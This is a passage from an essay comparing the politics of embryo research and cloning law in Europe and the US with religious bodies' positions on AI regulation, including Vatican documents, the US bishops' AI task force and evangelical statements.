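Danger is a better explanation. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. Cloning with human eggs proved difficult too. The South Korean scientist Woo Suk Hwang claimed in 2004 to have obtained stem cells from a cloned embryo, but investigators found that he had invented the results and used more than 2,000 eggs (Isasi and Knoppers 2006, *Mind the Gap*). Scientists in Oregon did obtain such cells in 2013, but taking cells from a five-day embryo is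 much easier than bringing a healthy child to birth. A doctor who tried to clone a child would need many women willing to go through failed pregnancies.

Few people have a strong reason to volunteer for cloning. Antinori's 700 couples, if they existed, were a tiny share of the infertile, and most infertile couples can use IVF or a donor. Cloning offers more than these only to people who insist on a genetic link to their child but have no usable eggs or sperm, or who want to copy a particular person.

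Many scientists also opposed reproductive cloning. The Holy See (2001) opposed embryo research, but it noted with approval that scientists at an Academy of Sciences meeting, including pioneers of animal cloning, had rejected reproductive cloning as a "dangerous adventure". Besides their moral objection, the scientists had a selfish reason to oppose it, because a deformed cloned baby might have led legislators to ban research cloning too.

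Norms alone would probably not have been enough to prevent human cloning. Scientists also agreed that nobody should yet make gene-edited babies, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had made two. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Gene editing was cheap by then and worked in ordinary IVF embryos, so one determined scientist with a small team could do it, whereas cloning never became that easy.

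### Cloning as a precedent for AI

Campaigners for slowing down AI have used cloning as evidence that a technology can be restrained. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. It listed human cloning among the technologies that society had already paused. The AI researcher Katja Grace made the argument more carefully in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), in response to people who think that competition between countries makes restraint hopeless. She pointed out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or human genetic modification, although they never formally coordinated and might have gained an advantage from it.

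The UN's failure to agree a treaty on cloning supports Grace's point. States held back from cloning without a global agreement, so the lack of one on AI does not prove that every country will race ahead.

But the reasons they held back mostly do not apply to AI. Cloning a baby has little commercial or military value, whereas companies and armies already want more capable AI. Failures in cloning would also be visible and would harm the mother and child in the clinic, but an AI model can be useful to the people who build it while endangering others or causing harm only later. The world could survive a few violations of a cloning ban, but if the worst fears about AI are right, it might not survive a single violation of an AI ban.

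The UN negotiations may be a closer parallel to AI law than the absence of cloned humans. Suppose governments drafting an AI agreement all accept a ban on one use, such as letting a model launch nuclear weapons. People who want to stop such models from being built at all could object, as the Holy See did, that banning one use permits the rest. They would have less reason to object than opponents of a partial cloning ban had. Willson argued that a partial cloning ban would itself require the destruction of embryos, but a ban on one dangerous use of AI would not require anyone to commit the wrong that its critics want to prevent.

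## How far religion and church–state ties explain national differences

The cases so far point in different directions. Britain, where bishops sit in Parliament, licensed embryo research, while France, which recognises no church, started with a ban much like Germany's. Italy and Spain, both Catholic, passed opposite laws within a few years of each other. Comparing two countries can make religion look decisive or irrelevant, depending on which two are chosen, so political scientists have compared many countries at once, which means turning each country's law into a number.

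### Turning a law into a number

The sociologists Präg and Mills (2017), in *Cultural determinants influence assisted reproduction usage in Europe*, used one of the simpler indices. They scored countries from 0 to 9 using reports by national experts. A country got one point if single women could have fertility treatment, another if lesbian women could, and one each for donated sperm, donated eggs, donated embryos, surrogacy, sex selection, insemination with a dead man's sperm, and non-anonymous donors.

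By these rules, Britain's law in 2010 earns eight points. Clinics could treat single women and lesbian couples (two points) and use donated sperm, eggs and embryos (three). They could also treat a surrogate (one) and use a dead man's sperm if he had agreed in writing (one). Children conceived from donations made since 2005 could learn the donor's name at eighteen (one). Britain misses the ninth point because parents could choose a child's sex only to avoid a serious inherited disease, though an expert might reasonably have counted that as sex selection. Italy scores zero for the same year, since Law 40 banned donors and surrogates and allowed treatment only for opposite-sex couples with both partners living. In 2014 the Constitutional Court allowed donated eggs and sperm, which raised Italy's score to at least two without a vote in Parliament.

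The index weights every item equally, and Präg and Mills admit that their selection of items might seem arbitrary. More importantly for embryo law, the index leaves out research, so the prison penalties that scientists can face in Germany don't lower the country's score.

Other researchers measure different things, and a country's rank can depend heavily on the scale. Political scientists who compared Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain graded doctors' freedom to use seven techniques, from 0 for a ban to 3 for full autonomy, and added a score for public funding. A government can therefore score as more permissive by funding more treatment, even if it permits nothing new. Freedom of Research's *Research with embryos* grades stages of research as prohibited, restricted or permitted. *Live and let…?* (2005) measured the strictness of embryo research laws in 21 countries.

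### Does the largest church predict the law?

Alhomaidan and Alhomaidan (2018), in *The impact of religion on human embryonic stem cell regulations*, sorted fourteen rich countries by largest denomination and examined five of them. They concluded that denomination does not predict stem cell rules, because Britain, Germany and the United States, which they class as Protestant, regulate the research very differently from one another, as do Catholic Italy and Spain.

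Their coding of countries by religion is crude. Germany has about as many Catholics as Protestants, and its Catholic bishops co-wrote the 1989 declaration against embryo research. They count Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland as Catholic despite their long Protestant traditions. Alhomaidan and Alhomaidan also write that 90 per cent of Italians and 94 per cent of Spaniards follow the Church's teachings, which can only be true of nominal membership. And they chose five countries whose laws differ, so their comparison cannot show how often countries with the same religion have similar laws.

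Better evidence supports a weaker version of their conclusion. In November 2005, seven governments asked the European Union to exclude stem cell research from its next funding programme (Allum, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2017, *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research*). Six represented mainly Catholic countries (Austria, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Slovakia), and the seventh was Germany's. No mainly Protestant or Orthodox country signed, but neither did Belgium, France, Ireland, Portugal or Spain, which are also mainly Catholic. A Catholic population seems to have made a government more likely to object.

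Religion may also affect when a law changes more than how permissive it eventually becomes. In *Brake Rather Than Barrier*, Knill, Preidel and Nebel (2014) tracked abortion and same-sex partnership laws in Western Europe from 1960 to 2010. Catholic countries ended up about as permissive as Protestant ones. Some took longer, but only where other conditions helped the Church. Austria had a Catholic majority throughout, yet it legalised abortion early and recognised same-sex couples late, so the Catholic majority alone cannot explain the difference in timing.

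A larger comparison, of abortion and euthanasia laws in 26 countries over fifty years, did find that the dominant denomination mattered, and that its effect depended on how religious the population was. The effect also grew and then shrank over time, so a study of the peak years will show a strong religious influence while a study of a later decade will show little. This helps explain why earlier findings were so contradictory. The peak also comes at different times for different issues. By around 2010 religion no longer mattered much for abortion law but still mattered a great deal for euthanasia law.

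None of this work on timing measured embryo research, but embryo laws have changed in a similar way. *Mending the Gaps* (2022), which covers stem cell rules in 46 European countries, describes a gradual loosening. Denmark, Norway and Iceland dropped bans or moratoria in the mid-2000s and allowed research on surplus embryos. The Catholic Church remained a powerful obstacle in Italy but could not stop the Spanish reforms. Hennig, in *Discursive Strategies of Catholic Churches in Assisted Reproduction Technology (ART) Regulation*, found a similar pattern in fertility law in Poland and Spain, where the bishops fought in public but the rules eventually became more permissive.

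### Does the church–state arrangement matter?

The 26-country comparison also found that denomination had the same effect on abortion and euthanasia law whatever the formal relationship between church and state. Embryo law is broadly consistent with that result. In the early 2000s England, Denmark and Norway all had established churches, but Britain had been licensing embryo research since 1990, while Denmark and Norway had not yet lifted their restrictions on it.

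Some political scientists still regard church–state ties as a main influence on a church's chance to intervene. This could be true even if those ties don't determine policy, because a church's privileges may get it a hearing without getting it the result it wants, as happened to the English bishops in 1990.

Formal church–state ties may be the wrong thing to measure. The political scientist Grzymala-Busse (2014) argues in *Weapons of the Meek* that churches get their way mainly through direct access to state institutions, and less through allied parties or believers' votes. A bishop whom ministers consult while drafting a bill has such access whether or not the constitution mentions his church. Ireland has no established church, yet *Mending the Gaps* credits the Catholic Church with helping to prevent a stem cell law, against the national bioethics committee's advice. The Church still did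 not get the outcome it wanted, because a Supreme Court ruling left embryo research legal with no specific rules.

Grzymala-Busse's explanation is also plausible for Israel, where the committee drafting the cloning law met at the Chief Rabbis' offices. But it is hard to test across many countries because private access to policymakers leaves few records and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

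### Does a confessional party change the outcome?

Three political scientists, Isabelle Engeli, Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Lars Thorup Larsen, argue that a confessional party, meaning one founded on a religious identity, can lead to less strict laws. Euchner and Preidel (2018) set out their reasoning in *Dropping the Curtain*. A Christian Democratic party needs both devout and secular voters, and a clear line on abortion or embryos will annoy one group or the other, so the party would rather not discuss the matter. Its secular rivals have a strong incentive to force a discussion, so moral questions reach parliament more often.

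Where there is no large confessional party, nobody has such an incentive. Parties treat these questions as matters of conscience or leave them to officials, and an old restriction can survive because no politician gains by attacking it. The evidence comes from a comparison of four countries on five moral issues, including assisted reproduction and same-sex marriage. Britain and Denmark, which have no strong confessional party, ended up less permissive than the Netherlands and Spain, which have one.

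Four countries are a small sample, and embryo research fits the pattern badly. British scientists may create embryos for research, while Dutch scientists may use only surplus ones. The British Parliament also debated embryos at length, even though it had no confessional party that rivals could use the issue against.

Belgium fits the argument much better. According to Martani and Eichinger (2025), in *Governance of research with supernumerary embryos, stem cells and embryo-models*, a report for the Swiss government, Christian Democrats sat in every Belgian coalition for decades and avoided the issue of embryo research when they governed with the Socialists. Belgium did not sign the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, mainly because lawmakers did not want to bind a future parliament. In 1999 socialists, liberals and greens formed a government without the Christian Democrats. Belgium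 passed an embryo research law in 2003 and a fertility law in 2007. Its scientists may now create embryos if surplus ones cannot meet a study's needs, and the federal commission that reviews each project can block one only by a two-thirds majority.

The Dutch Christian Democrats were out of office from 1994 to 2002. The Embryo Act, passed in 2002, bans making embryos for research. A later government proposed partly lifting the ban, but in 2017 the ChristenUnie, a Protestant party with five of the 150 seats in the lower house, joined a coalition that had a majority of one, and the proposal went no further. A religious party with few voters can therefore keep a rule in place if the larger parties cannot govern without it.

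Italy is a problem for the theory, because its strict law came ten years after its Christian Democratic party collapsed.

Euchner and Preidel studied which members of the German Bundestag put gay marriage, prostitution and stem cell research on the agenda between 1998 and 2002, and estimated how much a deputy's party, denomination and religious commitment affected the odds of doing so. Catholic deputies mostly kept these subjects off the agenda, while non-Catholics raised them. When parties relaxed discipline, however, Catholics proposed restrictive rules. Being Catholic mattered more than religious commitment. About 70 per cent of the Catholic deputies were Christian Democrats, but half of the very religious deputies belonged to secular parties.

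The study shows the theory's mechanism operating in individual politicians, and it suggests that a church with one clear teaching influences its members more than general piety does. But the Christian Democrats spent those four years in opposition, so the study can't show how their Catholic deputies behave when their party is in government.

### Earlier laws

Western European rules on stem cell research ranged from general bans to broad permission. The promise of cures and new companies can't explain these differences, because every rich country shared it. Political scientists have studied the causes using qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record whether each country has or lacks certain conditions and look for the combinations that go with each outcome. The factor that stood out was a country's earlier law on assisted reproduction, which had a strong and systematic effect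 on its later stem cell rules.

Britain and Germany show this mechanism clearly. Britain had a licensing authority in 1990, so in 2001 ministers only had to add to the list of permitted research purposes. Germany had made it a crime to harm an embryo, so supporters of stem cell research had to work around the law by importing cells.

This finding leaves the earlier law to be explained. If churches influenced a law in 1990 that still governs research in 2026, a researcher who counts bishops' statements and church members that year may find almost no connection between religion and the rules, even though churches helped shape them.

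In statistical comparisons, parties, political institutions, economic interests and culture together account fairly well for embryo research laws across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but they do not predict a law as strict as Germany's. German deputies also do not seem to have been simply guessing what the Constitutional Court would allow. The remaining explanation is the Nazi past combined with the German habit of arguing about embryos in constitutional terms. Since Switzerland wrote a strict first law without that past, the combination probably does more to explain why the German law has lasted than why it was passed.

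### Few countries, overlapping causes

All these comparisons have too few countries to separate the explanations easily. Perhaps twenty to thirty-five countries have usable data, and there are at least five explanations. Präg and Mills had 35 countries and still left half of their variables out of the main model because the sample was too small. One unusual country, such as Germany, can change the result.

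Religious tradition, church–state ties and the strength of confessional parties also tend to vary together. In the 1990s Denmark and Sweden were both Lutheran, with an established church and no large confessional party. Austria and Belgium were both Catholic, cooperated formally with the Church and had a powerful Christian Democratic party. No statistical method can separate the effects of three causes that always appear together. Separating them requires countries that combine them differently, such as the Netherlands, and there are few of these.

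Governments also copy one another. Britain was the first to put the 14-day rule into law, and Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Sweden use it too, so the five countries' laws are not independent cases.

Finally, laws change faster than religions do. Between 2004 and 2015 Italian judges removed most of the limits on fertility treatment, and between 1994 and 2013 France went from prohibiting embryo research to permitting it. The share of Catholics in either country changed far less, so it cannot be the immediate cause of these sharp changes, though it may affect how long they take.

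### What the public thinks

Public opinion varies less than the laws do. Allum and colleagues compared surveys taken in 2005, at the height of the stem cell dispute, of about 25,000 people in the European Union, 2,000 in Canada and 1,200 in the United States. Most people in all three places supported stem cell research if the government regulated it tightly. So opinion cannot explain why the German parliament made it a crime to derive stem cells from embryos while the British parliament allowed it under licence.

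Allum and colleagues found that how often people attended religious services was more closely linked to opposition to the research in the United States than in Canada or Europe. In judging the research, Americans gave more weight to whether it was morally acceptable, Europeans gave more to whether it would benefit society, and Canadians gave the two about equal weight. Many devout people in all three regions approved of it.

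The surveys worded their questions differently. Americans and Canadians heard that the research had led to breakthroughs in understanding diabetes, multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease. Europeans heard only that the cells might treat "certain diseases", which could have made them look slightly less supportive than they were. AICGS (2011), an American institute that studies Germany, traces the split between religious and secular Americans over embryo research to the 1980s and reports that it began to weaken in the early 2000s. The 2005 surveys were therefore probably taken when religion was near its greatest influence on American views of the issue.

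Präg and Mills examined why some European countries use much more IVF than others. They compared treatment rates in 2010 with a 2008 survey that asked people how far artificial insemination or IVF could be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. A country's average answer accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in use between countries, twice as much as national wealth did. The size of the Catholic population was unrelated to use. Poland, Italy, Slovenia and Spain are all at least three-quarters Catholic, but their use of IVF differed widely. Countries with a larger share of Protestants used more IVF, but the link disappeared once Präg and Mills allowed for wealth and public approval.

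Their 0-to-9 index of legal access had no relationship with use. Ukraine and Kazakhstan allowed nearly everything and had few patients, probably because few could pay. Approval may be a result of use as well as a cause, since people who know a child born through IVF tend to find it easier to justify. Treatment abroad also complicates comparisons between countries. An Italian couple who bought donor eggs in Spain in 2010, for example, added to the Spanish total.

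### Did strict laws cost innovation?

Scientists who opposed strict laws often warned that their country would fall behind. Fink (2007), in *Ethics vs. Innovation?*, tested this warning on the OECD countries and found it only partly right. Countries with strict embryo research laws did produce less innovation in stem cell research, but most of the gap reflected long-standing differences in how countries organise and fund science, which predated the laws. Permissive laws did not guarantee innovative biotechnology companies, and where such companies did succeed, their success was sometimes an unplanned by-product.

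Fink was writing nine years after the first human embryonic stem cell lines were created, and he expected any effect of the laws themselves to appear only in the long term. His result therefore counts against the claim that a ban quickly damages the economy. It does not show whether thirty-five years of the German Act have driven away researchers.

### The map today

Martani and Eichinger's comparison of seven countries allows a rough check of all three explanations against current law. The table lists the laws they describe alongside each country's religious and political background.

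| Country | Research on human embryos | Main Christian tradition | Church–state arrangement | Large Christian Democratic party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Allowed, including on embryos made for research | Catholic | Cooperation | Yes |
| Britain | Allowed, including on embryos made for research | Protestant | Established church in England | No |
| Sweden | Allowed, including on embryos made for research | Protestant | Established church until 2000 | No |
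| France | Surplus embryos only | Catholic | Separation | No |
| Netherlands | Surplus embryos only | Mixed | Separation | Yes, until 2010 |
| Germany | Banned | Mixed | Cooperation | Yes |
| Italy | Banned | Catholic | Cooperation | Yes, until 1994 |

No simple explanation based on religion or church–state ties fits every country. Belgium and Italy share a religion, a church–state arrangement and a Christian Democratic tradition, but Belgium's law is at the permissive end of the scale and Italy's is at the restrictive end. An established church is not a reliable sign of permissiveness either. Denmark and Norway had established churches, as Britain and Sweden did, but were slower to allow embryo research, and Sweden itself used to forbid making embryos for research.

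The seven countries' laws fit better with who held power when each parliament wrote its first law on the subject. Christian Democrats governed Germany in 1990, and Catholic politicians in both coalitions supplied the majority in Italy in 2004. Both countries passed bans. Belgium and the Netherlands passed their laws under governments without Christian Democrats, and both permit research. Norway, which is not in the table, also fits. It dropped its ban after a government led by a Christian Democrat, the Lutheran priest Kjell Magne Bondevik, lost office in 2005.

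France fits this account poorly, because it passed a ban without having a large confessional party and later dropped the ban. The account was also developed from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on other countries.

Switzerland may soon provide such a test. Its voters approved a stem cell law in 2004 that bans research on the embryos themselves. The government is preparing a revision and commissioned Martani and Eichinger's report for that purpose. The successor to the Swiss Christian Democratic party is still in the governing coalition, so if Switzerland lifts the ban, it won't be because Christian Democrats are out of office.

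## What religious bodies ask of AI law

In 1987 the Vatican's doctrinal office asked legislators to make experiments on embryos a crime. When it addressed AI in January 2025, it asked mainly that a person always be accountable for what a machine does, and it called for few outright bans.

### The Vatican's two texts

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) asks for laws under which "all legal entities remain accountable for the use of AI". People who rely on a system would share responsibility with the company that built it. The doctrinal office wrote the document with the department for culture and education, and Pope Francis approved it. It argues that only a human being can be a moral agent, someone who chooses freely and accepts the consequences, so a machine can pick among options but cannot be to blame for the result. It adds that engineers often cannot reconstruct how a large neural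 network, the kind of software behind current AI, reached its answer, so each person involved can blame somebody else when something goes wrong.

Some of the Vatican's other requests would be easy to turn into law. It repeated Francis's call for a ban on using weapons that find and strike targets without human intervention, and it insisted that doctors must never hand decisions about treatment to AI. It also wanted regulators to watch for excessive surveillance and governments to regulate faked images and recordings carefully. It was much vaguer about work. It said that AI should assist human judgement, not replace it, and that the international community should make jobs and fair wages a high priority, but it did not say whether a company may dismiss staff because a model can do their work.

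Some AI researchers fear that advanced systems could threaten humanity's survival. The Vatican thought this danger deserved serious attention, but considered misuse by people with bad intentions "more immediate and pressing". It conceded that humans may lose some control over AI as models learn more independently.

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a papal letter that carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the founding text of modern Catholic teaching on workers and employers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Signing it on that date linked AI to the Church's teaching on labour, which has a quite different history from its teaching on embryos.

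In paragraphs 104 to 110, Leo asked for legal frameworks and independent oversight, and accepted that AI development may at times have to slow down. *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes his appeal for regulation capable of "curbing the distorting effects of technological power". Independent oversight is a more specific request than the accountability the Vatican asked for a year earlier, because it implies an inspector the companies do not control.

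Leo also objected to a morality "determined by a few". AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and prefer some answers, so somebody has to choose the values behind that training. Even if a model passed every safety test, a handful of executives could still decide what millions of users hear from it about right and wrong. Laws that deal only with dangerous abilities don't address this problem. But the remedy isn't obvious, because any other group that chose the values, including a group of bishops, would also be small.

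### Agreement on responsibility, disagreement on war and growth

The broadest religious agreement on AI is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian minister. The signatories promised to make AI transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023, and leaders of Buddhist, Shinto and other Asian traditions signed in Hiroshima in July 2024. People who disagree about God, and in several cases about IVF, could all accept these principles, partly because the principles are very general. The Rome Call has no inspectors or penalties, so Microsoft and IBM risked little by signing.

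Jewish and Islamic authorities have mostly dealt with AI as they did with IVF, by ruling on what believers may do. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who concluded that people remain responsible for what autonomous machines do on their behalf. This is close to the Vatican's position, but Nevins was addressing observant Jews, not a parliament. Some Muslim governments, however, have themselves written religious principles for AI. ICESCO, an organisation of Muslim states, launched a charter on AI for the Islamic world in Riyadh in 2024. Saudi Arabia was a partner in the charter and is one of the largest investors in AI, so its government has a commercial interest in how strict such principles become.

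American evangelicals share the Vatican's belief that God gave human beings a dignity no machine can have. In June 2023 the Southern Baptists passed a resolution asking leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care. Four years earlier their public policy arm had published a fuller evangelical statement of principles, which differs from the Vatican's position on two points.

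The evangelical statement and the Vatican differ over AI in war. The evangelical statement accepts that AI may save lives in combat and asks for "human oversight or review" of any lethal action it takes. That condition could allow a weapon to choose its own targets while an officer supervised. The Vatican would not accept such a weapon, and quoted Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Both say that moral responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but the evangelicals think supervision is enough to keep it with a person.

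The Vatican and the evangelicals also differ on economic growth. The Vatican worries that a few companies will take most of the gains from AI and that human labour will lose its value. The evangelicals worry about work too, but partly for the sake of the worker's character, and they warned against using AI as a reason to live a life of pure leisure. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump asking for rapid development of AI tools that help cure diseases. They opposed only autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control. An AI company could accept most of that letter and keep growing as fast as it liked, at least until its models became dangerous. The Vatican's concern about concentrated power already applies to such a company.

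American Catholics have also argued over which level of government should regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that sought to replace state AI laws with a single federal policy. Heatherington (2026) interviewed Taylor Black, who directs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America and also works for Microsoft, in *Trump's order and Pope Leo's vision for regulating AI*. Black granted that a patchwork of state laws is hard on small firms. But he argued from subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent authority should handle a matter, that states must keep real power to enforce the law, especially where children are at risk. He wanted any federal law to return authority to the states automatically if federal enforcement proved inadequate.

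Subsidiarity does not settle who should regulate AI, because which authority is competent depends on the harm. A state attorney general may be the right person to pursue a chatbot company that harms local children, but no single state can do much about a model that helps someone attack computers in fifty countries. The Vatican said that families, companies, governments and international organisations should each act at their proper level, but did not assign particular tasks to any of them.

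### The American bishops in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the board of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) met representatives of technology firms. The USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the board then set up a task force under Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San José, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley. Afterwards more than a dozen bishops went to the Capitol to ask members of Congress for "meaningful safety guardrails" and for a law to protect children online, which Scanlon identifies as the Kids Online Safety Act. Congress was about to recess until after the November elections, so the bishops could not have expected quick action.

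Two months later Cantú reported to all the American bishops in Baltimore. The task force will train bishops, work with Catholic universities and lobby for legislation, according to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026). Cantú wanted the Church to avoid both "naïve enthusiasm" and "unfounded fear". In the Associated Press' *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026), he promised the group would keep watching AI's effects on jobs.

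Nobody can yet trace a clause of federal law to this campaign. Senators had introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, four years before the task force existed, so the bishops were supporting an existing bill. Their request for guardrails is too general to link to a particular clause. The USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence* is closer to a bill, since the bishops' communications committee supports a "regulatory framework for AI ethics" covering data protection, accountability, bias and jobs. But it leaves Congress to decide which companies the law covers, what they must do and who can punish them. A ten-point list from the USCCB, published after the encyclical, adds privacy, the environment and international cooperation but is no more specific about the law.

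Opponents of embryo research had a demand that was much easier to write into law. The Dickey–Wicker rider was one short clause, and it was clear what research it would stop.

The bishops can also act without Congress. In November they changed their investment guidelines, which many Catholic institutions follow, to exclude companies whose AI fails "to safeguard the dignity of the human person". The Associated Press reports that they will also press companies to protect children from exploitation online and to support workers who lose their jobs to automation. A company might take notice if enough Catholic investors sold its shares together, but investment managers would first have to agree on which companies fail the test, and the wording gives them little guidance.

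### Bishops, theologians and European law

Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, sat on a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018. Early in 2018 he published ten "commandments" for AI, the last of which said that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt or destroy. That April the committee proposed an ethical code of five principles. The last matched Croft's final commandment nearly word for word but added the power to deceive, and the principle on education closely resembled another of his commandments. Croft may have taken some of these ideas from the committee's discussions, so the borrowing could have gone both ways. Parliament has never made the code law, and Britain has no general AI statute.

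The Anglican Bishop of Coventry, Christopher Cocksworth, later sat on a Lords committee on AI in weapons. Its December 2023 report, which he put his name to, recommended that Britain work for an international ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons, so it stopped well short of what Rome wants. Bishops could sit on both AI committees because they had seats in the Lords, as Richard Harries did when he chaired the committee on stem cells. But Harries's committee was reviewing regulations already in force, while the AI committees could only advise ministers who had no bill to amend.

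Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to hold a regular dialogue with churches and non-religious philosophical organisations. In 2020 COMECE, the joint body of the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, commented on the European Commission's plans for AI. The AI Act that followed contains several things churches have wanted, including human oversight of high-risk systems and a ban on some forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour. Consumer groups, academics and the Commission's own expert group wanted these too, and the expert group's 2019 guidelines had put human oversight first. The Vatican's criticism of social scoring in *Antiqua et Nova* cannot have been the source of the ban, because the Commission proposed the ban in 2021, before the document was published.

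The Act forbids companies to use people's faces or other bodily data to work out their religious beliefs. The same clause protects political opinions and trade union membership, and the list resembles the sensitive categories in the EU's older data protection law, so the drafters could have included religion without the churches asking for it. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so if the churches hoped it would regulate military AI, they failed.

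In Germany the churches exert influence through individuals. The German Ethics Council published a long opinion on humans and machines in March 2023, when its members included a Protestant regional bishop, Petra Bahr, several Christian theologians, and Jewish and Muslim members. The council mainly asked whether a use of AI widens or narrows people's scope to act, in medicine, schools, public debate and government offices. This question resembles both Kant's ideas and the churches' teaching, so the test's source is hard to identify, as it was with the Embryo Protection Act. In the embryo debate, however, the Protestant church had taken a position on the status of an embryo in a dish, which the constitutional judges had left open. The council's opinion on AI filled no comparable gap in the law, and the Commission had written its draft of the AI Act two years earlier.

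The Holy See also has a formal role in the talks on autonomous weapons that governments have held since 2014 under the convention on inhumane weapons. It is a full party to that convention, whereas it could only observe the UN General Assembly's talks on cloning. It has argued in the weapons talks for a binding treaty, but decisions there require consensus, and no treaty had been produced by the end of 2025. In June 2024 Francis made the same request to the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, at their summit in Italy.

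### What religious people think

Opinion surveys on AI usually compare countries, age groups or supporters of different parties, and cover religion much less than the stem cell surveys of 2005 did. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. Italy is mostly Catholic, while Protestants are the largest religious group in the United States, so their similar levels of concern do not follow denominational lines.

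Pew also asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI well. Trust was highest in India, at 89 per cent, followed by Indonesia at 74 per cent and Israel at 72 per cent. It was lowest in Greece, at 22 per cent. Americans were almost evenly divided. Nearly everyone in Indonesia and Greece belongs to the country's majority faith, yet the two are near opposite ends of the list. The answers probably reflect how people see their governments more than they reflect religion or AI.

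A separate Pew survey of Americans in 2025 found that 73 per cent thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. This was one of the tasks they were least willing to give it. But people can object to AI giving religious advice without having an opinion on how the government should regulate AI developers.

The psychologists Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright tested more directly whether thinking about God affects trust in AI. In eight experiments with about 2,500 participants, published in 2023, they prompted some people to think about God and then offered advice from an AI or a human. Those prompted were more willing to take the AI's advice, apparently because thinking about God reminded them that all human judgement is fallible. If that holds, devotion might make people slightly less suspicious of AI, even as their bishops urge caution. The result needs confirmation,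 because experiments that rely on brief religious prompts have often failed when other researchers repeated them. It also concerns everyday recommendations rather than law.

### Why AI does not divide people as embryos did

Churches that press for AI regulation do not have to persuade anyone that workers and children are persons. The embryo dispute depended on whether embryos are persons, and a legislator who believed they are could hardly accept a compromise that only reduced the number destroyed. Almost everyone in a parliament agrees that companies should not harm children. Legislators disagree over how much protection is worth the burden it imposes, so they can give a church half of what it asks for without either side betraying a principle.

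Catholic bishops also have different allies on AI than on embryos, where their natural partners in Congress were Republicans. Scanlon reports that some Republicans have supported Trump's case for rapid AI development and asked companies to regulate themselves, while some Democrats have called for regulation. The bishops who asked for guardrails in September were therefore closer to some politicians who oppose them on abortion. Child safety appeals to both parties, which may be why the bishops chose to campaign for a children's bill.

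The Vatican has not dropped its older teaching. *Antiqua et Nova* gives the unborn child as an example of someone whose dignity does not depend on ability, and uses the same principle to deny that a skilful machine has dignity. A legislator can leave out the part about the unborn and still accept nearly all the requests about AI.

A few of those requests are for outright bans. The Vatican wants nobody to use weapons that choose their own human targets. In October 2025 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Pope Francis on AI, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Such a ban could divide people as sharply as the cloning treaty did, because opponents might reject even a slower or better supervised version of the project. But Benanti signed beside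 computer scientists and politicians with no religious motive, and the ban they proposed could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas the Holy See opposed research cloning on the grounds of the sanctity of life, and no laboratory evidence would have changed its position.

Because the churches do not seek a ban on one specific act in AI, it is also harder for them to show that a law is inadequate. Licensing embryo research was clearly a defeat for the Catholic Church, but almost any AI statute can be described as a guardrail. Governments could therefore credit the bishops' contribution while passing a weak law.

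### Expertise and standing

Cantú has accepted the obvious complaint that bishops know very little about AI. "We don't know much," he said in a video quoted by the Associated Press, though he added that the bishops were learning quickly. The task force has three academic consultants, including the bioethicist Charles Camosy, whose main concern is keeping human beings at the centre of health care.

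Religious bodies can best defend their role in AI law by pointing out that many of the questions are not technical. An engineer can estimate how often a diagnostic system makes mistakes but has no special authority to say who should compensate a patient harmed by one. The Catholic Church also has practical experience. According to the Catholic Health Association, Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day, so their managers already have to decide where to use AI and who checks its results.

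This reply covers the aims of a law better than its design. A law must also settle which models a company has to test, how, and what happens if one fails, and a good account of human dignity does not help much with that. John Habgood carried unusual authority in the British embryo debate because he could discuss the biology as well as the theology. The churches would be more useful to legislators if more of their representatives could do the same with AI.

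Critics can also question whether churches have the standing to speak about power and children. The Catholic Church concealed the sexual abuse of children in many countries for decades, and its own government falls short on independent oversight. That history is a good reason to refuse bishops any special authority over the rules, but not to reject the rules they propose, since a child-safety law protects children equally well whoever lobbied for it. The bishops might even cite their Church's record as evidence that institutions should not be left to investigate themselves.

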